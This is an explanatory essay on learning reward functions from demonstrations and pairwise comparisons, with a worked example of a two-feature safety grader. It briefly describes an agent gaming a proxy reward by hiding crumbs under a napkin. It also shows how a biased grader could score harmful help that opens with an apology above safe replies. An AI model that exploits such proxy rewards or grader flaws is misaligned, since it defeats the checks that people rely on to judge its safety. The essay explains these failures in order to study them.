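# Learning Rewards from Imperfect Demonstrations and Correcting Them with Pairwise Comparisons

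## Learning a reward from examples and comparisons

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which a program uses people's actions and stated preferences to infer what they want. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where an agent (such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model) tries out behaviours and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. The reward function assigns the scores, giving higher numbers to behaviour that people want more. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A trajectory is one recorded run of behaviour, such as a list of a robot arm's positions and motor commands, or one reply or conversation from a language model.

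A video game comes with a score, but most jobs don't, and writing one is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "clean" in terms of camera pixels and joint angles. A designer can write a rough substitute, but the agent will then maximise the substitute. If the reward depends on the camera image showing no crumbs, the agent can get the full reward by covering the crumbs with a napkin. Text has the same problem. If a developer wants a language model to refuse dangerous help and relies on a list of forbidden words, the model will refuse a chemistry teacher's harmless questions and answer a poisoner's carefully worded ones.

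The alternative is to learn the reward from people. A reward model is a trained model, usually a neural network, that computes a learned reward for a trajectory. Its training data can be demonstrations, which are trajectories that people offer as examples of what they want, or pairwise comparisons, which are judgements that one of two trajectories is better or that they are equally good. Developers mostly use the reward model to train a policy. They can also use it in a test as a grader, which is a model that scores or classifies the behaviour of the AI system being tested.

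### One rule for both kinds of evidence

A person's choice is evidence about their reward function only if we assume something about how the one leads to the other. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose what has the higher reward, but not reliably. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a general form and show that a surprising variety of human behaviour fits it, down to somebody switching a robot off. If a person chooses an option c from a set C, and R is their reward function, then

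P(c) = exp(β · R(c)) / (sum of exp(β · R(c′)) over every option c′ in C).

The probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward, where β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0, the person picks at random. When two options' rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time at β = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit, mistakes vanish, and each choice implies that the chosen option has at least as much reward as every other option in the set.

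Psychologists and economists have long used the exponential rule, and Jeon and colleagues add a derivation. They consider a person who settles for good enough, whose choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average and are otherwise as random as possible. The exponential rule follows from these assumptions, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. This justifies the formula for people who choose this way, but does not show that people do. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to modify the rule. Under the formula, the error rate approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, whereas real raters keep making slips however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95 per cent.

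Demonstrations and comparisons differ in the set C. When a person gives a demonstration, they choose one trajectory out of all those they could have produced. When they make a comparison, C has two members, A and B, and the general rule shrinks to

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β · R(A)) / (exp(β · R(A)) + exp(β · R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B)))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. The right-hand form is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, applied to the difference in reward. Elo ratings in chess work in a very similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

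Predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change them. Doubling every reward while halving β doesn't change them either, and many researchers set β to 1 and let the scale of the rewards account for it. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore has no natural zero or unit. Engineers fix this by rescaling when they train a policy, but it matters more for a grader, because a score of 3 has no meaning until somebody decides the cutoff for "acceptable".

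The learner uses Bayes' theorem to infer the reward function from a person's choice. It starts with a probability for each possible reward function, multiplies each by the probability the formula gives to the person's choice under that reward function, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The full calculation is usually impractical with large neural networks, so researchers instead look for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

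Jeon and colleagues illustrate the step with a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. The unknown reward has three weights, for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares a path across the rug with one around it, both ending at the goal, and prefers the detour. Treated as an inequality, this preference rules out every reward function that favours walking over the rug, which is half of the possibilities. It gives no information about the goal's weight, since both paths end there. If the person demonstrates the detour instead, this also rules out rewards that make the goal bad, because they could have stopped short of it, and rewards that favour a dirty rug, because they could have grazed the rug's edge.

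A demonstration gives the learner more information than a comparison because the person has, in effect, rejected many more alternatives. But nobody showed the person those alternatives, whereas a comparison puts both options on the screen. The learner therefore has to guess what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If a better path never occurred to the person, or they weren't skilled enough to steer it, the learner will still count it as a path they rejected.

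### What each kind of evidence is good for

Information theory gives a rough way to quantify this trade-off. It measures the information in an answer in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a comparison can yield at most one bit. Allowing "equally good" as a third answer raises the maximum to about 1.6. By contrast, a toy robot that makes ten moves, each in one of four directions, has about a million possible trajectories, so one demonstration could carry as much as 20 bits. Much of that information will be irrelevant to the reward, but the maximum is far higher than for a comparison, and it rises with every further move.

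Most comparisons provide less than the one bit of information they could. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that needs to learn how fast its owner wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would be ideal if the owner could answer reliably, because it splits the range exactly in half. But no human can tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is random and the car learns almost nothing.

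Comparisons are quick to make. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and averaged three to five seconds per answer. At that pace a person makes 720 to 1,200 comparisons an hour, each providing at most about one bit of information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate the actual yield at a few hundred bits an hour, which they consider seriously inefficient.

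Comparisons also require less skill than demonstrations, because a person can recognise that a task was done well without knowing how to do it. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of such judgements, and it is hard to see how anyone would have demonstrated one by controlling its joints. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) lists the usual reasons why demonstrations fall short even on ordinary tasks: remote control is awkward, robots have many joints to manage at once, and people have cognitive limits.

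Even a skilled person's demonstrations can misrepresent what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite work suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned from a competent driver's demonstrations could therefore drive more aggressively than the driver wants, and more demonstrations of the same sort would not help.

Comparisons are limited too, because people can only compare the behaviour they are shown. In most of these systems they see clips of the agent's own behaviour, and an agent that has learned little produces little worth judging. Ibarz and colleagues saw this in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a beginner can wander for a very long time without scoring. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress there. Across their experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level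 of play. Most of those runs used a simulated judge that answered from the game's hidden score, so the saving is better established for consistent answers than for human ones.

### Infer first, then refine

Given those strengths and weaknesses, the obvious plan is to use both demonstrations and comparisons. The learner first infers a rough reward function from demonstrations. It then corrects that function by training it further on comparisons, a stage called refinement.

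The two parts of this plan developed separately, and paired comparison is the older. *Paired Comparisons*, a survey by Bradley, one of the two statisticians behind the model, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main fields of use. Inferring rewards from behaviour, or inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper also noted that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Later methods, such as the maximum-entropy approach of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), used probability to choose among the candidates.

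Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treated IRL as a case of preference elicitation, the problem in decision theory of finding out what somebody prefers and by how much. They assumed that the demonstrator follows a version of the exponential rule and so makes mistakes, which means that a learner who works out the reward can do better than the demonstrator. The learner did do better in their tests on random decision problems and mazes. However, the demonstrators in those tests were programs that followed the assumed rule exactly, so the tests show what happens when the learner has the right model of the demonstrator's mistakes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis left asking the demonstrator questions to future work. Christiano and colleagues did ask real people questions, and used deep neural networks, but they used no demonstrations.

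Ibarz and colleagues then combined demonstrations and comparisons in Atari, and Bıyık and colleagues did so for robots. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), Brown, Ek and Mullins call training on demonstrations and then fine-tuning on comparisons the current standard approach. Methods that combine the two differ in how they use the demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues used them mainly to train an initial policy, and only in some runs also used them to train the reward model, through automatic comparisons that the demonstration always won. Developers of chat models often do something similar, training the language model to copy example replies before introducing comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues used demonstrations to shape the reward directly, by setting the learner's initial belief about the reward, which each comparison then updates.

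Bıyık and colleagues prove that, for a learner that picks its own questions to gain the most information, taking demonstrations first yields at least as much information as taking them last. The demonstrations provide the same information whenever they arrive, but a learner that already has them can ask more informative questions. The proof assumes that the exponential rule describes the demonstrator. If the driver in the earlier example is bolder than they want their car to be, the learner chooses its questions based on a mistaken belief about what the driver wants. Refinement can therefore fail by keeping too much of the first stage. It can also fail by keeping too little, since Brown and colleagues note that a network in its second round of training may forget information that only the demonstrations contained.

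### A grader with two features

A small example makes these failures easier to trace. It is an invented illustration and describes no real system. A developer wants a grader for safety tests in which people ask a language model for something dangerous. The grader sees two features of each reply. The first, h, is 1 if the reply gives usable harmful help and 0 otherwise. The second, r, is 1 if the reply contains refusal wording ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and 0 otherwise. The grader's reward function is a weighted sum,

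R = u · h + v · r,

and learning means finding the weights u and v. The people whose judgement the grader should reproduce care only about harm. Say that for them u = −2 and v = 0.

| Reply | h | r | Reward by people's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer, no refusal wording (a safe alternative, say) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain harmful help | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Harmful help that opens with a refusal | 1 | 1 | −2 |

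With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that these people will prefer a plain refusal to plain harmful help 88 per cent of the time. They are indifferent between a plain refusal and a harmless answer, so the model predicts an even split. If they wrote demonstrations by the same rule, 44 per cent would be harmless answers, 44 per cent would be plain refusals, and each of the two harmful types would make up 6 per cent.

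The reply in the last row of the table apologises, declines and then supplies the instructions. It is as bad as a reply that skips the apology, and a good grader gives both the same score. If the grader finishes its first stage of training with v above zero, it has an initial bias, which is a systematic error in the reward function before any comparison is used. It then scores replies higher for sounding like refusals. If v is larger than 2, a harmful reply that starts with an apology scores higher than a harmless one without an apology.

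## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The first stage of training infers the grader's weights u and v from example replies. Most methods for doing this build on maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues developed to model how people drive and choose routes. They describe their driving records as noisy and imperfect, so the method has never required demonstrators to always make the best choice.

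### Maximum-entropy IRL

The method applies the exponential rule to whole trajectories. With β at 1, a trajectory τ has the probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over every possible trajectory τ′.

Z is the normalising sum, which makes the probabilities add up to one. (If actions have partly random results, the formula also multiplies in the probability of each random step.) The learner looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most likely. The probability of the whole set is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of demonstrations gives

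L = (average reward of the demonstrations) − log Z.

Raising the reward of every trajectory by the same amount does not change L, because log Z rises by that amount too. L increases only if the demonstrations gain reward relative to the other trajectories the demonstrators could have taken.

To climb towards the highest L, the learner needs its slope, or gradient, for each weight. Say that R is a weighted sum of features, as in the grader. The first term of L then contributes the feature's average in the demonstrations. The slope of log Z is the feature's average over all possible trajectories, counting each with its probability p(τ), which is the average that the current reward predicts. The learner therefore changes each weight in proportion to

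(feature's average in the demonstrations) − (feature's average predicted by the current reward).

If drivers spend 70 per cent of their journeys on motorways and the current reward predicts 40 per cent, the weight on motorways goes up. Learning stops when the demonstrated and predicted averages match for every feature. Many probability distributions would have the right averages. The exponential one is the most random of them, meaning it has the highest entropy, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible about the demonstrators beyond those averages.

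Z is the hard part to compute. A computer can add up a million trajectories for a toy robot, but a real arm has an unlimited number. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes one remedy, which is to estimate the predicted average from samples. The method trains a policy on the current reward, records what it does, and reweights the recordings to correct for differences between the policy and p(τ). Early in training the policy rarely does what the demonstrators did, so half of the samples come from a rough model of the demonstrations.

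### The grader's first weights

The two-feature grader is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the developer collects 1,000 example replies, of which 5 per cent are harmful and 80 per cent contain refusal wording. Treat the four types of reply as the four options that the writers had. Then

Z = 1 + exp(u) + exp(v) + exp(u + v) = (1 + exp(u)) · (1 + exp(v)).

Because Z splits into a factor for each weight, the learner can fit the two weights separately. With both at zero, the model predicts that half of all replies are harmful and half contain refusal wording. The first gradient is 0.05 − 0.5 = −0.45 for u and 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 for v. After a step of that size, the predictions move to 39 per cent harmful and 57 per cent refusing, and the next gradients are smaller. The process settles where the predictions equal the data:

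u = ln(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94 and v = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = +1.39.

| Reply | Fitted score | Share of replies the fit predicts | Reward by people's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answer, no refusal wording | 0 | 19% | 0 |
| Plain refusal | 1.39 | 76% | 0 |
| Plain harmful help | −2.94 | 1% | −2 |
| Harmful help that opens with a refusal | −1.56 | 4% | −2 |

The fitted grader starts out biased because v is positive when it should be zero. People whose choices follow their own standard would use refusal wording half the time, but these writers used it far more often, perhaps out of habit. The likelihood has no term for habit, so all of the excess goes into the reward. The grader still ranks both harmless types above both harmful ones, since v is smaller than 2.94. But an apology at the start of a harmful reply narrows the gap between it and a harmless answer from 2.94 to 1.56.

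The fit also uses only the averages of the two features, so it ignores how often they occur together. If none of the 50 harmful replies in the sample contained an apology, the weights would be the same, and the model would still predict that 4 per cent of replies apologise and then help. A developer who cared about that combination would have to add a third feature for it.

### Bayesian IRL

Maximum likelihood returns one pair of weights, without measuring how strongly the data supports them. Bayesian IRL combines the same likelihood with Bayes' theorem to get a probability distribution over reward functions. In practice, the learner usually draws many reward functions from this distribution, so the more plausible ones appear more often. This is slow for robots because the learner must predict how a person would behave under each candidate reward.

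The calculation is easy for the grader. A flat prior treats every value of a weight as equally plausible before any data. With this prior and only 20 demonstrations, of which 16 contain refusal wording and one is harmful, there is a 95 per cent probability that v, the weight on refusal wording, lies between roughly 0.4 and 2.7. The range for u, the weight on harm, is wider, from −6.6 to −1.5, because one harmful reply is little evidence of how much people dislike harm. With 2,000 demonstrations in the same proportions, the range for v shrinks to between 1.28 and 1.50.

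So more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong value. The distribution accounts for random variation in which replies were collected, but not for a habit that all the writers share. A prior belief that v is near zero helps only while data is scarce. With a normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the most probable value of v is 1.08 after 20 demonstrations and 1.38 after 2,000.

The learner can still use the distribution to choose comparisons for refinement. Here, though, it would choose comparisons that test u, the more uncertain weight, rather than ones that reveal the bias in v.

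### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL (AIRL) avoids computing Z by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour under its current policy from the demonstrations. The classifier's output then supplies the reward for the next round of policy training. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy until the agent's behaviour is so close to the demonstrations that the classifier can't tell them apart.

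The classifier has a particular form. For a state s, an action a and the state s′ that follows, it puts the probability that the step came from a demonstration at

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent's current policy takes action a in state s, which the computer can simply look up. Only f has to be learned. The agent's reward for the step is

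log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a, s′) − log π(a|s).

Suppose f is −1 for some action and the agent takes it 5 per cent of the time. The classifier gives a probability D of 88 per cent that the step came from a demonstrator, and the agent earns a reward of 2.0, so it takes the action more often. When it does so 37 per cent of the time, D has fallen to one half and the reward to zero.

Fu and colleagues prove that this training follows the same gradient as maximum-entropy IRL, as long as the policy keeps up with the changing reward. An earlier method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also trains a policy against a classifier, but its classifier's formula doesn't include π. When GAIL succeeds, its classifier outputs 0.5 for everything, so the developer gets a good policy but no reward function. AIRL gives the developer both a policy and the reward function f. On standard simulated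 robots, with 50 demonstrations each, the two methods imitated about equally well. AIRL scored 1,239 and GAIL 1,359 on a four-legged "ant", and AIRL scored 1,840 and GAIL 1,643 on a running "half-cheetah".

However, the information left in f may be of little use. At the end of training, exp(f) equals the demonstrator's policy, so f may record only which action the demonstrator took in each state and not the purpose of those actions.

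### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations can't settle this, because different reward functions can produce identical behaviour. The simplest case is a constant added to every reward. A subtler one is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and change the reward to

r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below or equal to 1 by which the agent values each later step a little less. The extra terms work like a payment for climbing and an equal charge for coming down. With γ = 1, a robot that passes through potentials 0, 5 and 9 collects 5 and then 4, and any other route between the same two endpoints also collects 9. Since no route gains on any other, the best policy stays the same. Fu and colleagues cite a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell from 1999, which shows that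 this holds for every Φ. It also shows that shaping is the only change to a reward that is safe in this way if one doesn't know how the world responds to actions.

The equivalence no longer holds when the environment changes. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated agent in a small maze where it had to go around the left side of a wall, then moved the wall so that only the right side was open. Most of the learned rewards still favored the old route, which was now blocked. The exception was a version of AIRL that splits f into a reward g(s), which depends only on the state, and a shaping term γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which accounts for the rest of f. They prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward also depends only on the state and actions have predictable results.

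They then disabled and shrank two of the ant's front legs. An ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs and scored 130, while one trained on the true reward scored 316. The policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −59. But restricting the reward to states lowered the half-cheetah's score in the ordinary test from 1,840 to 892. The demonstrations in all these tests came from policies trained on the true reward, so the tests don't show how well the method works with careless demonstrators.

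Added constants do more damage to a grader than to an agent. Each demonstration from a language model's training data is a reply to a particular prompt, so Z sums over only the replies to that prompt. Adding 3 to the reward of every reply to one prompt therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged. The two-weight grader cannot add a constant for one prompt only, but a neural network that takes the prompt as input can.

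Suppose one prompt asks how to pick a lock and another how to make a nerve agent, and the network has added 3 to the score of every reply to the second. Plain harmful help with the nerve agent now scores 0.06, slightly more than a harmless answer about the lock. The added points don't change which of two replies to the same prompt scores higher, or the difference between two models' average scores on the same prompts. But if a developer sets one cutoff for "unsafe" across all prompts, the grader can pass the nerve-agent instructions. Shaping can similarly distort the scores of single steps in a long conversation, since it can move reward from one step to another without changing the total.

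Demonstrations can also leave the weights undetermined. If the writers could only choose between plain refusals and plain harmful help, and refused 95 per cent of the time, the data determines only the difference v − u, which is 2.94. A grader with u = −2.94 and v = 0 fits the data perfectly, but so does one with u = 0 and v = 2.94, which only detects apologies.

### Demonstration-only methods for language models

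A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar point out in *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) that this makes the environment unusually simple, because the text so far and the next token fully determine the next state. But Z is still infeasible to compute, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 100-token replies has about 470 digits.

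Most developers use supervised fine-tuning at this stage, which trains the model to copy the example replies without inferring a reward. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) infers a reward from the same examples. It uses the human-written reply as the demonstration and the current model's reply to the same prompt as the negative example. Training raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of the model's reply. This is the maximum-entropy gradient with the model's replies as the prediction.

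What the weights mean also depends on the starting model. Training keeps the policy close to that model, so the reward only has to account for how the demonstrations differ from the model's replies. If harm and refusal wording occur independently, each fitted weight is the log-odds of the feature in the demonstrations minus its log-odds in the starting model's replies. In the grader example, 80 per cent of the demonstrations contain refusal wording. If the starting model also uses it 80 per cent of the time, v is zero and the bias disappears. If the starting model uses it 95 per cent of the time, v is −1.56 and the grader penalises it. Similarly, if the starting model gives harmful help in 5 per cent of its replies, as often as the demonstrators do, u is zero and the grader does not penalise harm, even though the demonstrators avoided it 95 per cent of the time.

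Li and colleagues tested directly whether the reward adds anything. They trained only on the preferred replies from a public set of comparisons, then compared how the models treated those replies and the rejected ones, which were not used in training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave the rejected replies the higher probability, while both of their reward-based methods favoured the preferred ones. Their gains on general benchmarks are small. A 7-billion-parameter model rose from 59.48 to 61.03 on an average of six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and SPIN, a method they show to be a special case of their own, reached 61.02. These tests measure the policy, but a developer who wants a grader needs to know how good the reward is.

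Sun and van der Schaar train a classifier on two sets of replies and use its log-odds as the reward, as in AIRL but without the repeated rounds. Their demonstrations came from GPT-4, and they wanted to improve much smaller models (GPT-2 and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma). They argue that a classifier trained to separate GPT-4's replies from a small model's will pick up on GPT-4's verbs and formatting, because those are the easiest ways to tell the two apart. They therefore fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations and use its replies as the positive examples. The negatives come from the same model before fine-tuning, so the two sets have nearly the same source and differ mainly in what the model learned from the demonstrations.

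To test the rewards, the researchers had the fine-tuned model write many replies to each prompt and used the reward to pick the best. On the harmlessness prompts, which were meant to provoke harmful replies, GPT-4 as judge preferred the picked replies to the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones 68 per cent of the time, preferred the ordinary ones 18 per cent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. Against replies picked by a reward model trained on comparisons, those picked by the demonstration-only reward won 42 per cent and lost 23 per cent on the harmlessness prompts, but won 32 per cent and lost 38 per cent on the helpfulness prompts. That is a good result for a method that needs no comparisons, but GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the outcome, so some of the advantage may come from a bias towards its own style. GPT-4's content filter also left only 25,600 demonstrations for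 42,500 harmlessness prompts, and the prompts without one were probably among the most dangerous.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat the cycle of reward and policy training several times. In their first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise from 10,000 summaries written by a larger model. Its win rate against the larger model, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 24 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 33 per cent with their method. The method used no comparisons directly, but the larger model had been trained on human comparisons, which therefore influenced the demonstrations indirectly.

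Their second experiment used UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, and tested the reward model on RewardBench. This benchmark contains pairs of replies in which one is known to be better, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| RewardBench category | Starting model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Harder chat | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
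| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

Average accuracy rose by 14 points, but accuracy on safety fell to chance. For a safety grader, that drop matters more than the higher average. The log-odds calculation suggests a reason, though the experiment doesn't test it. In ordinary conversations, the demonstrations and the model's own replies may hardly differ in how harmful they are. Training on them would then give the reward little information about harm, and it would instead favor longer or more polished replies.

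### Rewards written as code

Such failures would be easier to catch if people could read the reward function, but they can't interpret a neural network's weights. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the reward function as a Python program. The language model first drafts a batch of programs from some demonstrations. AIRL's classification objective then measures how well each program gives high values to the demonstrated states and low values to other states, which serve as negative examples. The language model receives one of the better programs, along with the states that program scores wrongly, and writes a corrected version. The search keeps the best programs and repeats for up to 100 generations. On some tasks, the researchers also train an agent on the best program and add the agent's behaviour to the negative examples.

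On BabyAI, a set of small grid-world tasks such as fetching a ball or opening a door, eight demonstrations per task were enough for GRACE. Agents trained on a single GRACE reward for many tasks succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with the true reward and 31 per cent for GAIL, which had 2,000 demonstrations per task. These demonstrations also came from an ideal demonstrator, a program that solves the levels perfectly. On a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers, GRACE's best score was 5,921 and AIRL's was 6,512.

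Even so, some of the rewards were wrong, and the errors were visible in the code. When the task was to open two doors in a given order, the programs often ignored the order. When it was to sort coloured balls into rooms, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. Sapora and colleagues say that a relevant negative example easily fixes such errors. Their printed reward for setting a timer on an Android phone gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 more for correct digits and 100 for an exact match. According to a comment in the code, the match counts even if nobody has started the timer, so a reviewer can quickly decide whether that is acceptable.

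Readable code doesn't always reveal a purpose. The program for a one-legged hopping robot gives a bonus when the sixth number in its state is positive, with the explanation that this number is typically positive in expert states. Like the apology detector, it rewards something that goes along with good behaviour. Two of the program's comments are also wrong, since they describe a bonus for negative values of the first two numbers where the code lowers the reward. Harmful help in free text would also be hard to define in code, because there is no simple test for it and the program may end up relying on a list of forbidden words. Sapora and colleagues suggest that the code could call trained models to recognise difficult concepts, such as a cat in a picture. In a safety grader, a neural network would then be making the most important judgement again.

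## How flawed demonstrations distort the inferred reward

The maximum-entropy fit assumes that mistakes are random and that mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Any other influence on the demonstrations ends up in the inferred reward function, as the writers' habit of apologising did. Some flaws produce the same numbers in the data but need different remedies.

### What each flaw does to the weights

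Random slips do the least damage. Suppose a clerical error replaces 20 per cent of the 1,000 example replies with replies drawn at random from the four types. Half of the random replies are harmful and half contain refusal wording. The harmful share therefore rises from 5 to 14 per cent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50), and the share with refusal wording falls from 80 to 74 per cent (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50). The fitted weights become

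u = ln(0.14 / 0.86) = −1.82 and v = ln(0.74 / 0.26) = +1.05,

where they used to be −2.94 and +1.39. Both keep their signs, and the grader still ranks the four types of reply in the same order. It would do so with any share of random replies short of 100 per cent.

The noise also changes the relative sizes of the weights. The weight on harm shrinks by 38 per cent and the weight on refusal wording by only 25 per cent, because a few random replies make the most difference where the writers were nearly unanimous. This can change which of two language models gets the higher average score. Suppose model A gives harmful help 10 percentage points more often than model B and uses refusal wording 19 points more often. The original grader scores A 0.03 lower than B, while the grader trained on noisy data scores A 0.02 higher. A learner that knows the share of random replies can correct these distortions,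 since (0.14 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 0.8 gives back the original 5 per cent.

The effect of the refusal habit is harder to undo, because lack of skill can produce the same numbers. Suppose the writers have no such habit, but on 60 per cent of the prompts they don't know enough to write a safe and useful answer, so they refuse. On the other 40 per cent they split evenly between refusing and answering. Refusal wording then appears in 60 + 20 = 80 per cent of their replies, and v is again 1.39. Hiring better-informed writers would fix the problem in this case, but not if the refusals came from habit.

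False beliefs have a similar effect. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random mistakes has to attribute the late nights and missed deadline to the student's preferences.

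In the grader's case, the writers might fail to recognise the danger in 20 per cent of the prompts, perhaps because it involves chemistry they never studied. If they choose between harmful and harmless answers at random on those prompts, the harmful share is 14 per cent and u is −1.82, the same as with random slips. But these errors are all in chemistry, so a neural network that takes the prompts as input can learn to give harm no penalty there and the full penalty everywhere else.

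| What happened | Harmful replies | Replies with refusal wording | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers follow people's own standard | 12% | 50% | −2.00 | 0 |
| Writers refuse out of habit | 5% | 80% | −2.94 | +1.39 |
| Writers can't write a safe answer to 60% of prompts | 5% | 80% | −2.94 | +1.39 |
| Habit, and 20% of replies are random | 14% | 74% | −1.82 | +1.05 |
| Habit, and writers miss the danger in 20% of prompts | 14% | 80% | −1.82 | +1.39 |

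People also plan in systematically inconsistent ways. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, people typically choose the larger sum, but on day 30 some take the $100. Shah and colleagues simulated planners with this inconsistency on a small map. One planner didn't foresee the temptation, so it set out for a large reward, came near a smaller one and stayed there. Another foresaw it and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the smaller reward. A learner that ignores the inconsistency could conclude that the first planner likes the small reward best and that the second dislikes it, although both have the same reward function.

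A bias can also help the learner. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of the value of the rewards near it, so their path gives no information about those rewards. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one is larger. The learner still has to know that the person is over-optimistic. If it assumed the person was rational, it would probably overestimate how much they wanted the reward.

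Gaps in coverage affect the scores differently depending on whether replies or prompts are missing. If the writers never gave some type of reply to the prompts they saw, its score falls as if they had rejected it. If a whole class of prompts is missing, such as long conversations, the demonstrations don't constrain the scores for those prompts, and the network extrapolates.

Mixing good and bad demonstrators pulls the inferred reward towards that of the bad ones. Suppose a careful writer gives harmful help in 1 per cent of 500 replies and a careless one in 9 per cent of another 500. Fitted separately, their weights on harm are −4.60 and −2.31. Pooling the replies gives a harm rate of 5 per cent and a weight of −2.94, much closer to the careless writer's. Some methods train a classifier to spot the better demonstrations and give those more weight. But as Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024) point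 out in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, a policy that only imitates the demonstrations can't perform better than they do.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

All of these examples take what the writers wanted as given, but a learner doesn't know it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation could reveal it. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. They assume the learner knows the resulting policy, π = p(R), perfectly but observes nothing else.

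Observing π can't rule out any reward function, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann give three explanations that fit any behaviour. A person may want nothing and act as they do regardless. They may want exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for every other. Or they may hate everything they do and always pick the worst option. For the grader, 80 per cent refusal wording therefore fits writers who like that wording, writers who don't care but use it out of habit, and writers who dislike it and reliably act against their own wishes.

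This is a more serious problem than the ambiguity from potential shaping. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and observing people in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that remains. Neither is true when the person's rationality is unknown. For any policy an agent adopts, there is a reward function compatible with the observations under which the agent loses at least half of the maximum possible loss.

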